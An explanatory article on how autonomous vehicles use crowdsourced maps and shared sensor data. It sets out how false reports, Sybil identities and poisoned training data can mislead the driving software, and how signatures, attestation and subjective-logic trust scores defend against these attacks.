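# Security of autonomous vehicle perception that relies on outside maps and fleet data

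## How autonomous vehicles use maps and data from other fleets

An autonomous vehicle is a road vehicle whose software steers, accelerates and brakes in place of a human driver, on some or all roads. The software uses cameras, radar (which measures distance and speed with radio waves) and often lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses). Many autonomous vehicles also use information that their own sensors did not gather. This is usually a map, increasingly built from observations made by other people's cars. In some research systems, vehicles also exchange live sensor data.

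Autonomous vehicles use outside data to make up for the limits of their sensors. *High Definition Map Mapping and Update* (Wijaya, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) points out that bad weather degrades sensors and a camera cannot see round a bend, whereas a detailed map can describe the road more than 200 metres ahead. But the vehicle's operator then depends on strangers' cars and other companies' servers. Some of the data they send may be false, and the driving software may act on it.

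### Maps and who makes them

Phones and dashboards use standard-definition (SD) maps, which show roads and how they connect but not exact lane geometry. A high-definition (HD) map records lane boundaries, centrelines, crossings, signs and traffic lights to within centimetres or decimetres. People in the industry commonly expect accuracy of 10 to 20 centimetres, although Wijaya and colleagues knew of no official international document that sets this figure. They also cite a figure of 32 centimetres for the fixed parts of the map, derived from the size of the vehicle. By either figure, a lane boundary half a metre out of place is a serious error.

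Some map contents go out of date quickly. Wijaya and colleagues describe an industry model that sorts them by how fast they change: lanes and traffic rules over days or longer, road works and lane closures over hours, fallen trees and badly parked cars over minutes, and the positions of other road users over seconds. Survey vehicles with expensive equipment cannot revisit every road that often, so companies use crowdsourced maps, which they build or update from observations sent in by many vehicles, often with different owners. Wijaya and colleagues identify uncertainty as the main drawback of these maps, since ordinary cars carry cheaper and less consistent sensors. Information that changes quickly is also harder to check, because fewer vehicles can confirm it before another vehicle relies on it.

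### One lane boundary, from one car to another

Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driver-assistance technology, collects road data from customers' cars through a system called Road Experience Management (REM). Each car's front camera films the road, and software on board picks out features such as lane lines. This software is typically a neural network, a program that engineers train on examples instead of writing its rules by hand. According to Mobileye's *REM™ Gives Our Autonomous Vehicles the HD Maps They Need* (2021), the car uploads small packets of already classified data, about 10 kilobytes per kilometre of road, instead of raw images. This saves bandwidth and protects privacy, but the cloud receives the car's interpretation of the scene with little data for checking it. If the network mistakes a seam of tar for a lane line, for example, the mistake is hard to detect from the packet.

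Cloud software compares each packet with the stored map and updates the map where it detects a change. Mobileye's *Road Experience Management* describes map generation as fully automated, unlike the manual or semi-automatic production of conventional HD maps. Other vehicles, which may come from a different manufacturer, then receive the updated boundary.

The receiving vehicle first has to align the map with its surroundings. In this step, called localisation, the software estimates the vehicle's position and heading, together called its pose. Satellite positioning gives a rough position, and motion sensors track movement from there. The software then matches the lane lines and signs in view against those in the map. Conventional code commonly combines these measurements, often with a Kalman filter, a formula that weights each one by its expected error. If the expected error in sideways position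 is about 30 centimetres for the filter's own prediction and about 10 centimetres for the map match, the map match gets a weight of 0.3² / (0.3² + 0.1²), or 0.9. A lane line mapped half a metre from its real position would then shift the estimated position by 45 centimetres in a single correction. Engineers usually add a test that discards measurements far from the prediction, which stops a sudden jump more readily than a slow drift.

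Perception comes next or runs at the same time. The software finds other road users, signs and lanes in the sensor data, mostly with neural networks. Some of these networks perform online map construction, predicting the local lane map from the vehicle's own sensors while it drives. Researchers score the result by mean average precision (mAP), which measures how completely and correctly the network finds the map elements. A higher score is better. A developer can also give the network an existing map as an extra input, called a map prior, so that it can fill in lines hidden by a lorry or by rain. Training, rather than a rule written by an engineer, determines how much the network relies on the map when it disagrees with the camera, and developers can find this out only by testing.

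Once the software has located the lanes and road users, it predicts where the others will go. The lane map also helps with this, because cars mostly follow lanes. Developers use both statistical formulas and neural networks for these predictions. Planning software then picks a path that stays inside the boundary, and control software turns the path into steering and braking commands. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a review of 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception, explains that each module relies on the previous module's output being correct. A misplaced boundary on the map can therefore cause errors in the pose, the forecast for the car in the next lane and the chosen path, even when every module works as designed.

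The boundary may also be used later as training data, because developers record drives and train the next version of their networks on them. Researchers who build networks for online map construction generally use the HD map of the recorded roads as ground truth, so the network learns to reproduce errors in that map.

### The supply in commercial use

Mobileye (2026) reports that REM gathered data from more than 8 million vehicles and 34 billion miles of driving in the previous year, covering over 95 percent of public roads in the United States and Europe. The figures come from the company's July announcement of an agreement with Stellantis, the parent company of Jeep and Chrysler. Mobileye states that the data will support selected driver-assistance features in certain future models, from lane keeping on unmarked roads to hands-free driving in designated areas, where the driver must still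 watch the road. The first applications are due in some American models in 2027. Mobileye does not promise driverless Stellantis cars in the announcement. According to CNA's *Mobileye to supply Stellantis with cloud-based driver assistance technology*, Stellantis will be the fifth of the world's ten largest carmakers to contribute data to REM, so its cars would both supply data to the shared map and use it.

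Bee Maps gathers its data with dashcams in commercial fleets such as delivery vans. Bee Maps (2025) announced in July that Volkswagen ADMT, the Volkswagen subsidiary that tests autonomous vehicles in the United States, had selected its data to support testing operations. The stated purpose is limited to more precise pick-up and drop-off points and better routing to them, and nothing in the announcement shows that the data steers a vehicle. Volkswagen renamed the subsidiary MOIA America in early 2026, according to Volkswagen Group's *MOIA America to deploy autonomous ID. Buzz vehicles on the Uber platform*. Beep's *MOIA America to expand into new US markets through strategic partnership* (2026) shows that the subsidiary's vehicles use a self-driving system from Mobileye, but it does not mention REM.

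Unlike Mobileye, Bee Maps collects still images that can be used to check its detections. According to Bee Maps (2026), its cameras detect signs, lights and lane markings, give each a position and a confidence score, and also upload blurred still images. A first detection is only a candidate. Its score rises as other dashcams independently confirm it, and the company eventually retires features that later drives do not find. Bee Maps offers the data to customers who validate HD maps, build driving datasets or train world models, which are networks that learn to predict how a scene will develop. Developers could therefore buy data from strangers' dashcams to train driving software, although the offer does not show that any particular carmaker has done so.

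The Dutch mapping company TomTom supplies maps more directly for the driving task. TomTom (2026) announced in January that CARIAD, Volkswagen's software company, will use its maps as a core component of automated driving systems, for functions from speed assistance to hands-free driving. TomTom combines data from car sensors, survey vehicles and aerial sources. It also uses learned models to make maps. In the same month, TomTom (2026) presented lane-level maps from what it calls an AI-powered map factory, with lane geometry already available across Germany. These models can introduce errors before any vehicle receives the map, even without an attacker.

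A recall by Waymo, the American robotaxi operator, shows how much can depend on a map update. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo vehicle came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit, detected water that might be impassable, slowed, and drove on, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo's filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator. That day Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to bar its vehicles from driving in additional conditions with a high risk of flooding on faster roads. The interim fix reached all 3,791 affected driving systems the same day. NHTSA's acknowledgement of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), lists the map update as part of the interim remedy and the final remedy as still under development.

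Neither document indicates that any of the map data came from outside Waymo, so the case provides no evidence about crowdsourcing. But it does show that a map update can deliver a safety fix to a whole fleet within a day. An attacker who could block such an update, or restore the previous map, would do harm without adding false data to the map.

### Live data from other vehicles

A map does not show a pedestrian hidden behind a parked van, but an oncoming car's sensors may detect her. In collaborative perception, vehicles share sensor data or results computed from it so that each can detect more. In early fusion, they share raw sensor data, which preserves the most detail but needs the most bandwidth. In late fusion, they share only lists of detected objects with their positions and sizes. In intermediate fusion, each vehicle sends neural features, the arrays of numbers its neural network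 computes between the raw data and the final result, and the receiving vehicle's network merges them with its own.

Security depends on this choice. Ordinary code can test an object list for plausibility, for instance by rejecting a car that stands inside a building. Neural features offer no such handle, since no person can read a pedestrian off them directly. (Much of the literature, Khan and colleagues included, also uses "early fusion" and "late fusion" for combining the camera, lidar and radar of a single car, where no outside party takes part.)

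### Four places where false data can enter

A trust boundary is a point where data from a less trusted source enters a more trusted part of a system, and security engineers expect a check there. The lane boundary data crosses several trust boundaries, and an attacker has four main ways in.

An attacker can send false reports to a map that vehicles share, such as observations of a road edge that does not exist. The usual protection is to wait until contributors agree. This relies on an honest-majority assumption, which means that most of the sources reporting on the same thing tell the truth. In a Sybil attack, one attacker poses as many independent contributors to create a false majority. The real majority may be small on quiet roads. One speed-limit sign on a Los Angeles boulevard, which Bee Maps offers as an example of continuous validation, had 15 observations in about 18 months, or roughly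 one every five weeks.

An attacker can also target the map itself rather than its contributors, by altering it at the supplier or in transit, or by withholding an update, as in the Waymo example. The third attack route is live data from other vehicles. A false message can report a car that isn't there or hide a real one, and the receiving vehicle may have only a fraction of a second to judge it and few other sources to check it against.

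The fourth kind of outside data is training data, which can cause harm later, once a model has been trained on it. Data poisoning is the corruption of training data so that the trained model makes errors. One form plants a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, so the model still passes ordinary tests. For some models and training methods, researchers can compute a poisoning certificate, a proof that no poisoning up to a stated size can push a prediction or the model's error past a given bound. An evasion attack instead alters an input while the vehicle is driving to make a trained model err. Once that attack ends, the next clean input gives a normal result, whereas a poisoned model stays faulty until someone retrains or replaces it. A false map entry can do both kinds of damage. It can mislead the vehicles that use the map, and if a developer trains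 on data from those drives, it can also become an incorrect label in the training data.

The right defense also depends on whether the sender is lying. If a contributor fabricates a report, the fleet operator can in principle identify and exclude it. But honest contributors can also send false data. If someone paints a misleading line on the road, every passing car will report the same false boundary, even though the cars are working correctly. Excluding contributors doesn't help in that case, and counting how many independent vehicles agree makes the false boundary seem more credible.

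Companies keep their map-making and driving software private, so most of what researchers know about these attacks comes from tests on open research models. Of the 48 studies that Khan and colleagues reviewed, most used recorded datasets or simulation, and only some included physical trials. Forty-one altered the raw input to a vehicle's own sensors, while far fewer targeted the processing or fusion that follows. A successful attack on a research model shows a weakness in its method, but outsiders can seldom tell whether a production vehicle that uses the method shares the weakness or has further checks against it. This gap between research and production is widest for collaborative perception, in which vehicles share neural features, a technique still largely confined to the laboratory. Crowdsourced maps already reach customers' cars, but the code that determines when to accept a report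 is the hardest part for outside researchers to test.

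## What signatures and trust scores establish about outside data

Before a map supplier or a vehicle acts on an outside report, its software can check who sent the report, whether anyone changed it on the way, and which program produced it. A report can pass all these checks and still be false. Researchers have therefore proposed that the vehicle also calculate a trust score for a piece of data and compare it with the level of trust the driving task requires.

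### Drawing a trust boundary

Engineers find trust boundaries by listing every data flow between components, marking the points where a different person or company takes control, and recording what the receiving side checks there. Carmakers already do much of this work in a threat analysis and risk assessment, a procedure in ISO/SAE 21434, the international standard for vehicle cybersecurity. Analysts define the function and its limits, identify the data that needs protection, describe how someone could tamper with it, and rate each risk from 1 to 5 by the attack's potential harm and feasibility.

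For a lane boundary in a crowdsourced map, the list could look like this:

| Crossing | Who takes control | Reasonable checks |
|---|---|---|
| Road to contributor's camera | Contributor's car | Agreement with the car's other sensors |
| Contributor's car to cloud | Map supplier | Signature from an enrolled car; approved software; agreement with other contributors |
| Cloud to receiving car | Operator of the receiving car | Supplier's signature; version no older than the current map |
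| Communication unit to driving computer | Another computer in the same car | Protected internal network; plausible size and place of the change |
| Recorded drive to training set | Developer of the next model | Record of origin; comparison of labels with images |

Data also crosses boundaries inside a car. *WIP*, a work-in-progress paper by Hermann, Trkulja and colleagues (2024), traces a position from the satellite receiver to the main vehicle computer through a zonal controller, a computer that relays data for one part of the car. An attacker who controls the zonal controller can change the position before it enters the next protected link. Trust also falls along such a chain. If each of three links has a belief of 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, the belief in the position when it reaches the vehicle computer is 0.9³, or about 0.73.

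*Creating Trust in Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024), a white paper from 5GAA, an association of car and telecommunications companies, lists maps, positioning data and sensor information as outside inputs whose integrity matters for automated driving. It also covers servers that mobile networks place close to the road. If one operator's software runs on another operator's server, 5GAA advises treating that server as a hostile environment.

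### Signatures, certificates, attestation and provenance

To sign a message, the sender's computer uses a secret number, its private key, to calculate a short code from the message. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the code matches the message. A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed exactly this message, but not that the message is recent. An attacker can record a genuine warning and send it again an hour later, or supply last month's signed map, so the signed part needs a time or version number that the receiver checks.

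The receiver also needs to know whose key it is. An authority that the receiver already trusts signs a certificate stating that the key's holder belongs to the scheme and may send certain kinds of message. According to the EU research project CONNECT, the European certificate system for road traffic controls access, authenticates senders, protects messages against alteration and protects drivers' privacy. Such systems usually protect privacy by letting cars sign under changing pseudonyms, which makes it harder to tell whether five messages come from five cars or from one.

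Hardware attestation adds evidence about the sender's software. A protected chip calculates a fingerprint of each program as the computer loads it and signs the list of results. The receiver, or a service it relies on, compares the list with the fingerprints of approved programs. A match proves that genuine hardware loaded approved software. An attacker may still break in later, so some systems repeat the checks while the programs run. A computer can also keep sensitive programs in a trusted execution environment, a compartment of the processor that blocks access even when an attacker controls the rest of the machine, as CORDIS's *Trustworthy data is key to rolling out automated vehicles* explains. Attestation does not detect mistakes made by approved software, so a car that reports a seam of tar as a lane line still passes if nobody has altered its software.

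A provenance record shows which device collected the data, when, and which programs or people changed it afterwards. If each party signs its own entry together with a fingerprint of the previous one, later changes to the history become visible. A supplier that discovers a faulty camera model can use the record to find and withdraw every map feature that depends on it, and a developer can do the same with training data. The record can't show whether the first entry was true. CONNECT developed a related tool, a blockchain-based mechanism for recording attestation data, according to CORDIS's *Project Results*, but attestation data describes the state of a device rather than the history of a lane line.

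Even together, these four kinds of proof do not establish that a message is true. A correctly signed message from a genuine car with approved software can still be false because a sensor has worn out, someone has painted a misleading line, or the owner feeds the car false signals. 5GAA's *A Framework for Dynamic Trustworthiness Assessment in Cooperative and Automated Vehicles* (2025) starts from this problem. In its sample risk assessment for warnings between cars, a man-in-the-middle attack on the radio link rates 1 out of 5, spoofing on the link rates 2, and tampering with the sending car rates 3. Signatures protect the link, but they don't protect against tampering that happens before the car signs a message.

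### Opinions that allow for missing evidence

Subjective logic gives a vehicle a way to trust data by degrees. It expresses an opinion about a statement, such as "the lane ahead is closed", in four numbers. Belief *b* is the weight of evidence for the statement and disbelief *d* the weight against it. Uncertainty *u* is the weight that the evidence leaves open. The base rate *a* is the probability that the statement is true before any evidence comes in. *PaTAS* (2025), which applies the method to trust in neural networks, uses the same definition, with the condition that

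b + d + u = 1.

To get a single number, the projected probability, the software adds a share of the uncertainty to the belief:

P = b + a·u.

A report with b = 0.6, d = 0.1, u = 0.3 and a = 0.5 has a projected probability of 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3, or 0.75.

Recording belief (b), disbelief (d) and uncertainty (u) separately distinguishes a lack of evidence from conflicting evidence, which a single probability cannot do. With a base rate of 0.5, a vehicle with no evidence (u = 1) calculates P = 0.5, and so does a vehicle with plenty of evenly divided evidence (b = d = 0.5). More observations would probably help the first vehicle, while the second vehicle's evidence suggests that some of its sources are wrong.

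Software can calculate an opinion by counting. Given *r* pieces of evidence for a statement, *s* against it and a prior weight *W*, usually set to 2,

b = r / (r + s + W), d = s / (r + s + W), u = W / (r + s + W).

With a prior weight *W* of 2, two pieces of evidence for a claim and one against it give belief b = 0.4, disbelief d = 0.2 and uncertainty u = 0.4. A larger *W* makes uncertainty shrink more slowly as evidence accumulates, and 5GAA lists how to choose it as an open problem.

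A vehicle also has to allow for doubts about the sender. Under the rule in *A Survey on Quantitative Modeling of Trust in Online Social Networks* (2026), it multiplies the report's belief and disbelief by its own belief in the sender, and counts the rest as uncertainty. If the report above comes from a sender trusted with belief 0.8, then

- b = 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48
- d = 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08
- u = 1 − 0.48 − 0.08 = 0.44
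- P = 0.48 + 0.5 × 0.44 = 0.70.

Under this rule, distrust of a sender produces uncertainty rather than disbelief. An unreliable car's report of a clear road isn't evidence of an obstacle. As belief in the sender falls to zero, the projected probability returns to the base rate, so the base rate should be realistic. If lane closures affect one road in a hundred, using a base rate of 0.01 lowers the projected probability of the discounted report from 0.70 to 0.48.

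*A Subjective-Logic-based Reliability Estimation Mechanism for Cooperative Information* (2019) points out that opinions in subjective logic correspond one-to-one to a standard family of probability distributions. The notation keeps track of uncertainty through a long calculation, but it can't make up for missing evidence.

### Actual and required trust

In its September 2025 white paper, 5GAA compares the Actual Trustworthiness Level, which is the opinion the vehicle calculates while driving, with the Required Trustworthiness Level, which the manufacturer fixes during design. The required level sets a minimum belief, a maximum disbelief and a maximum uncertainty, and the data has to meet all three.

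5GAA's example is a car that receives an emergency-braking warning from a car ahead and must decide whether to brake automatically. The limits come from a risk assessment:

- **Minimum belief, 0.52.** The manufacturer picks a baseline of 0.2 and divides the remaining 0.8 into five steps of 0.16. The worst relevant risk has level 3, two steps above the lowest, which gives 0.2 + 2 × 0.16.
- **Maximum disbelief, 0.175.** This is 1 minus the weighted harm of an attack. Safety harm scores 1 with a weight of 0.5, financial harm 0.5 with a weight of 0.2, and operational harm 0.75 with a weight of 0.3, for a total of 0.825.
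- **Maximum uncertainty, 0.4.** This comes from a table that allows less uncertainty when a function needs high assurance and the car is poor at detecting attacks.

To calculate the actual trust level, the receiving car checks how the sender handles the data, using evidence of transmission errors, network disruptions, and whether the program runs in isolation. It uses a fourth piece of evidence, a list of software measurements, to decide how far to trust the sending car as a whole. 5GAA calculates results for five cases and suggests how a car that can brake in stages could respond to each.

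| Evidence about the sender | Actual level (b, d, u) | Meets the limits? | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four positive | (0.77, 0, 0.22) | Yes | Up to half braking |
| One data-handling check negative | (0.66, 0.11, 0.23) | Yes | Up to full braking |
| Two data-handling checks negative | (0.43, 0.20, 0.37) | No | Up to quarter braking |
| All three data-handling checks negative | (0.33, 0.30, 0.37) | No | Notify the driver |
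| One data-handling check and the software list negative | (0.20, 0.265, 0.535) | No | Ignore the data |

The responses to the top two cases look reversed, because the car brakes harder on the less trusted data. A larger problem is that 5GAA divides trust in a sensor reading into integrity (nobody has tampered with it) and accuracy, but calculates only integrity. It also assumes that the sending car assigns complete belief to its own sensor. The evidence includes no check of the reported position against the road, so a well-protected car whose satellite receiver is 20 metres out would get the top score.

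Kargl (2022), in *Automotive Trust Models*, lists misbehaviour detection, reputation, code review and safety certification among the other possible sources of an opinion. Hermann and colleagues derive opinions from a computer's security controls, weighting each control by how much it reduces the total risk. In their example, which uses invented risk values, encrypting the internal network lowers the total from 18 to 10 and gets a weight of 0.30. They note that an opinion on the data itself needs other evidence. The 2019 study assessed data more directly by combining four tests of information from roadside units in a real-world experiment. Trust estimators for shared perception, such as MATE and SABER, also provide evidence about the data.

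The required level depends heavily on the manufacturer's choices. If the manufacturer gave all the weight to safety in the braking example, the maximum disbelief would drop from 0.175 to 0, and the car would reject the warning after a single negative check. 5GAA also derives much looser limits for messages from other cars (0.4, 0.70 and 0.6), reasoning that the receiving car relies mainly on its own sensors. But its braking example uses the stricter limits it derived for the car's own sensor data. Under the looser limits, a sender with two negative checks out of three would pass, and its warning could trigger the brakes.

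The choice of formula can also change the outcome, so two manufacturers with the same warning, evidence and limits could respond differently. 5GAA's figures imply that it discounts by the sender's projected probability, about 0.66 in this example, rather than by belief alone, which is 0.33. With the belief-only rule from the worked example, the case with one negative data-handling check comes to about (0.50, 0.17, 0.33). Belief then falls just short of 0.52, so a car that can only brake fully or not at all wouldn't brake, and one that brakes in stages might use no more than quarter braking.

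### What CONNECT built and tested

Much of 5GAA's method comes from CONNECT, a project that ran from September 2022 to August 2025. Its budget was 21.9 million euros, including a grant of 17.9 million (Arzoz Fernandez, 2025, *CONNECT Project*). Its main product is the Trust Assessment Framework, open-source software that turns evidence into subjective-logic opinions and updates them. Engineers first define the trust relationships and the evidence to monitor. While the vehicle is driving, the software collects attestation results and misbehaviour reports and compares the resulting trust with the required level, according to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*.

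The project tried the framework in three applications, one of which warns drivers of collisions at intersections. As CONNECT describes it, a roadside server collects attestation claims from vehicles, along with reports of suspicious messages. The server calculates a trust level for each vehicle and sends it to other cars. Each receiving car combines that level with its own tests of whether the reported movements are physically consistent, and the collision warning uses only the data that the car trusts. To protect privacy, vehicles summarise their attestation results and sign them with anonymous credentials.

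The other applications were adaptive cruise control that uses data from nearby cars, and the detection of slow-moving traffic, for which CORDIS describes a real-world demonstrator. CCAM Partnership's *CONNECT*, a summary from a European partnership for automated mobility, reports that the framework filtered out untrustworthy data at the intersection and assessed trust quickly in the cruise-control application, with little loss of performance. The summary gives no figures for how many false messages the framework caught or how many true ones it rejected, so it supports the claim that such a system can run, but not that its scores are accurate.

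### Sources that are not independent

According to the CCAM Partnership, the slow-traffic trial showed that combining opinions requires careful design to avoid double counting, where the same evidence enters the calculation more than once. This can happen in the intersection design, where a car reports a suspicious message to the server, the server lowers the sender's trust level, and the car then combines that level with the suspicion it reported.

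Cumulative fusion, the usual way to combine independent opinions, in effect adds up the evidence behind them. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) defines opinions as independent only if their underlying evidence doesn't overlap. For dependent opinions, 5GAA recommends averaging, which doesn't treat agreement as further evidence. But the first two rows of 5GAA's own table match cumulative fusion, while the other three match a plain average of the numbers.

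On its own, the discounted report from the worked example (b = 0.48, d = 0.08, u = 0.44) fails 5GAA's stricter limits on both belief and uncertainty. If the software counts it twice, as though two independent cars had sent it, cumulative fusion gives about (0.62, 0.10, 0.28), which passes. Ten copies give about (0.79, 0.13, 0.07), and ten honest cars that had passed the same painted line would produce the same result. Averaging the reports instead would leave the opinion unchanged.

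A Sybil attack exploits the same weakness, and the discount rule determines how easily it succeeds. Suppose a car has no information about a sender (u = 1) and uses a base rate of 0.5. The belief-only rule gives the sender's report no weight, while the rule implied by 5GAA's figures gives it a weight of one half. Under the second rule, two unknown senders who make the same false report with full confidence would together produce a belief of 0.67 and an uncertainty of 0.33, enough to meet the stricter limits. 5GAA doesn't calculate this case, but it follows from the formulas. A manufacturer could prevent this by giving unknown senders a much lower base rate, but its cars would then ignore honest cars on their first encounter.

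Recognising dependent reports requires information about their origin. A provenance record can show that two map features come from the same drive, but not that two separate drives passed the same painted line. Pseudonyms used to protect privacy make the task harder because they hide which reports come from the same car.

### When trust is too low

For a car that can only brake fully or not at all, 5GAA suggests either ignoring a warning that fails the limits or showing it to the driver. A car that brakes in stages has more options, including slowing down until its own sensors confirm the danger. The required trust level has to reflect two kinds of error, because ignoring a true warning may cause a collision and braking hard for a false one may cause a collision with the car behind. 5GAA bases the limits in its braking example only on the risk of an attack. It also sketches a version based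 on safety hazards, in which the danger of a warning that is never sent leads to a minimum belief of up to 0.4, but it calls this use of the method experimental.

An attacker may also want to reduce trust in an honest car. 5GAA lists false misconduct reports among the possible results of attacks on vehicle communication. A few such reports could lower the car's score until others ignored its warnings. The trust system therefore also has to assess whoever reports misconduct, which raises the same problems of evidence and independence.

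A vehicle that doesn't trust its map can rely on its own sensors only if it can drive safely without the map. It may have to slow down before a bend that its cameras can't see around, or stop if it has no other source for the lane layout. The vehicle also needs a rule for data that never arrives. If someone blocks a map update, the old map still has a valid signature, and no new data lowers its trust score. An expiry time would reveal the problem if the vehicle treats an expired map as untrusted.

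## False reports to crowdsourced maps

A map supplier can seldom tell from one car's report whether a lane has moved, so it combines reports from many cars. Its software aligns the drives, groups observations of the same feature, estimates the feature's position, and publishes the change once enough reports agree. Signatures and attestation limit who can send reports, but the supplier has to rely on this processing to detect false reports from accepted senders.

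### From many reports to one update

The software aligns the drives first because each car's satellite position is wrong by a different amount. In *B²F-Map*, Xie, Xia and colleagues (2026) build lane maps from production cars with one camera, a consumer-grade satellite receiver and motion sensors. Their cloud software adjusts all the drives together until the markings and signs seen by several cars line up. *Radar-based Pose Optimization for HD Map Generation* (2026) aligns drives by their radar points instead.

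Xie and colleagues tested their system on 70 kilometres of driving in two areas, with eight drives in each. The finished lane lines were on average 0.59 metres from their surveyed positions in one area and 0.76 metres in the other. Relative errors, which mostly exclude any shift of the whole map, averaged 0.12 and 0.08 metres. If the software checked only absolute position, a false report that moved one lane line by half a metre could pass for ordinary positioning error, but it would stand out when compared with the neighbouring lines.

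Next, the software decides which observations describe the same object. *Assessing the Impact of Fleet Size on Crowdsourced Mapping* (Badibanga Kalenda, Bonnifait and Mittet, 2026) compares ways of doing this on a simulated fleet that follows the route of a Renault test car past 33 traffic signs. The best method sorts observations by sign type and then applies DBSCAN, an algorithm that groups observations that lie close together and treats isolated ones as noise. With 50 vehicles, it reached an F1 score of 90.6 percent. F1 combines the share of mapped signs that exist with the share of real signs that the map contains. Without the sorting step, the score fell to 71.2 percent because signs of different types often share a pole.

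The effect of a false report also depends on how observations are grouped. The simulation's example setting for DBSCAN links observations up to 4 metres apart. False observations 1.5 metres from a real sign would join its group and shift its mapped position towards them. A cluster of false observations 20 metres down the road would form its own group and add a nonexistent sign to the map. DBSCAN would normally treat a single false observation there as noise.

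In the design that Badibanga Kalenda and colleagues simulate, the first report of a change prompts the cloud to request observations from every car that enters the area until the map reaches a required quality. The F1 score rose from about 0.75 with five vehicles to about 0.95 with more than 25, and the researchers suggest that about 30 journeys were enough on the route they used. Their simulated cars overlook 10 percent of signs, misread others and sometimes detect signs that aren't there, but none sends deliberately false reports. Thirty journeys is therefore an estimate of how many it takes to average out accidental errors. An attacker could exploit the design by sending a steady supply of contradictory reports, which might keep the quality below the required level and delay a genuine update.

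### How false reports move a mapped position

Suppose that 20 honest cars report a road edge at 0 metres and an attacker sends five reports that place it at 1.5 metres. The mean is

(20 × 0 + 5 × 1.5) / 25 = 0.30 metres.

The median is the middle value of the sorted reports, here the thirteenth of 25. It comes from an honest car, so the median stays at 0. A single extreme value can also shift the mean. One false report at 7.5 metres among the 20 honest ones would move it by 0.36 metres.

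The median limits the effect of false reports only while honest reports are in the majority. If 21 of the 41 reports are false, the median jumps to 1.5 metres and the mean moves to 0.77 metres, so an attacker with a majority does more damage to the median. A minority of false reports can also shift the median, because honest reports vary. If their errors have a standard deviation of 0.3 metres, five false reports on one side shift the median by about 9 centimetres.

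Many services weight reports by accuracy instead of counting them equally, which attackers can also exploit if the sender supplies the accuracy figure. The standard formula weights each report by one over the square of its expected error. If the 20 honest cars each state an expected error of 0.5 metres, their combined weight is 80. A single false report with a stated error of 0.1 metres has a weight of 100 and moves the edge by 0.83 metres. Xie and colleagues reduce this risk by also increasing the uncertainty of any lane line that lies far from the line that best fits all the drives. This works against a single false drive, but if false drives dominate the fit, the honest ones lose weight.

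A service can also discard any report that is too far from the current map. Suppose that at each update it collects new reports, discards those more than half a metre from the map, and moves the edge to the mean of the rest. If 20 honest cars report each time, an attacker who always sends five reports half a metre beyond the current map can move the edge only about 12 centimetres, because the honest reports keep the mean close to the true position. If only two honest cars report, the edge is 36 centimetres out after the first update and 61 centimetres out after the second. The honest reports are then more than half a metre from the map, so the filter discards them, and two updates later the edge is 1.6 metres out.

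### Quiet roads and the publication threshold

Quiet roads are the most vulnerable because an attacker only has to outnumber the few cars that pass. A supplier can require more matching reports before it changes the map, but honest updates then take longer. With a threshold of 30 reports, an update takes about seven hours on a road that produces 100 reports a day and about seven months on a road that produces one a week. Lowering the threshold to three reports cuts the delay on the quiet road to three weeks but lets an attacker change the map with three false identities.

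A real change looks like an attack at first. When workers move a lane, the first cars to report the new position contradict every earlier report. If the supplier takes the median of 20 old reports and the new ones, it needs 21 new reports before the map shows the new position, the same number an attacker would need. Giving old reports less weight updates the map sooner, but it also means fewer false reports are needed to change it. Wijaya and colleagues describe an update method with an adjustable setting for how aggressively the map changes.

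The supplier can require more evidence for some changes than for others. It might accept a temporary lane closure on little evidence, because a warning about road works is useless once the workers have left, but require much more before removing a barrier from the map. Attackers could then fake a lane closure more easily than the removal of a barrier. A false closure is less likely to cause a collision, but it can still divert traffic or stop a vehicle that has no other route.

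### The Waze experiments

In *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2016) tested such attacks on Waze, Google's phone navigation app, using software that posed as phones in moving cars. They chose almost empty roads, worked mostly between 2 and 5 a.m., and stopped a test if a real user came near.

One simulated slow car was enough to make a traffic jam appear on the map when no real users were around. The researchers got the same result on 18 other roads in five American states and British Columbia. They could also place false accidents, hazards and road closures anywhere they tried, and each stayed on the map for about 30 minutes. Two users in a row had to mark an event as "not there" to remove it. Google Maps did not show the false jams, but it did show false accidents, construction and objects on the road without further verification.

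To find out how Waze dealt with conflicting reports, Wang and colleagues sent groups of slow and fast simulated cars past the same place. The displayed speed fitted the formula

S = (S₁ × N₁ + A × N₂) / (N₁ + N₂),

where N₁ is the number of cars in the larger group, S₁ their speed, N₂ the number in the smaller group, and A the average speed of all the cars. Three cars at 10 mph and two at 30 mph have an average speed of 18 mph, but the formula gives 13.2 mph. This extra weight for the majority helps against a few stray readings and rewards an attacker who outnumbers the real drivers. In a 50-minute test, three slow cars that came back every ten minutes kept a jam on the map while two simulated normal drivers passed just as often.

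Wang and colleagues ran 1,000 simulated cars on one server, using only 2 percent of its processor capacity, and made the map show a traffic jam on a rural Texas highway for an hour.

### Finding fake cars by whom they have met

Wang and colleagues propose a defence that uses proof that phones have been physically close to each other. When two phones appear to be near each other, the map server instructs one to broadcast a random Wi-Fi network name. The other sends the name back to the server to prove that it is nearby. In road tests at about 65 mph, the second phone picked up the name 98 percent of the time within 80 metres and less than 10 percent of the time beyond 140 metres.

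The server records each meeting between two phones as a link in a network called a proximity graph. An attacker can link thousands of fake phones to one another but needs a real phone near real users to connect them to the rest of the graph. The server starts from a few places it trusts, such as known public Wi-Fi points, and calculates how likely a short random walk along the links is to end at each phone. It divides the result by the phone's number of links, so that a phone can't gain trust just by collecting links. Fake phones should rank lowest, because few links connect them to the rest of the graph and so few walks reach them.

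Wang and colleagues tested detection in simulation. They added 1,000 fake phones to a graph of 10,000 real users and measured the probability that a random fake ranks below a random real user, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. When the attacker connected the fakes through one real phone, the probability stayed above 0.983, even with 50,000 links to real users. The attacker needed to carry about 500 real phones past real users to bring it down to 0.5.

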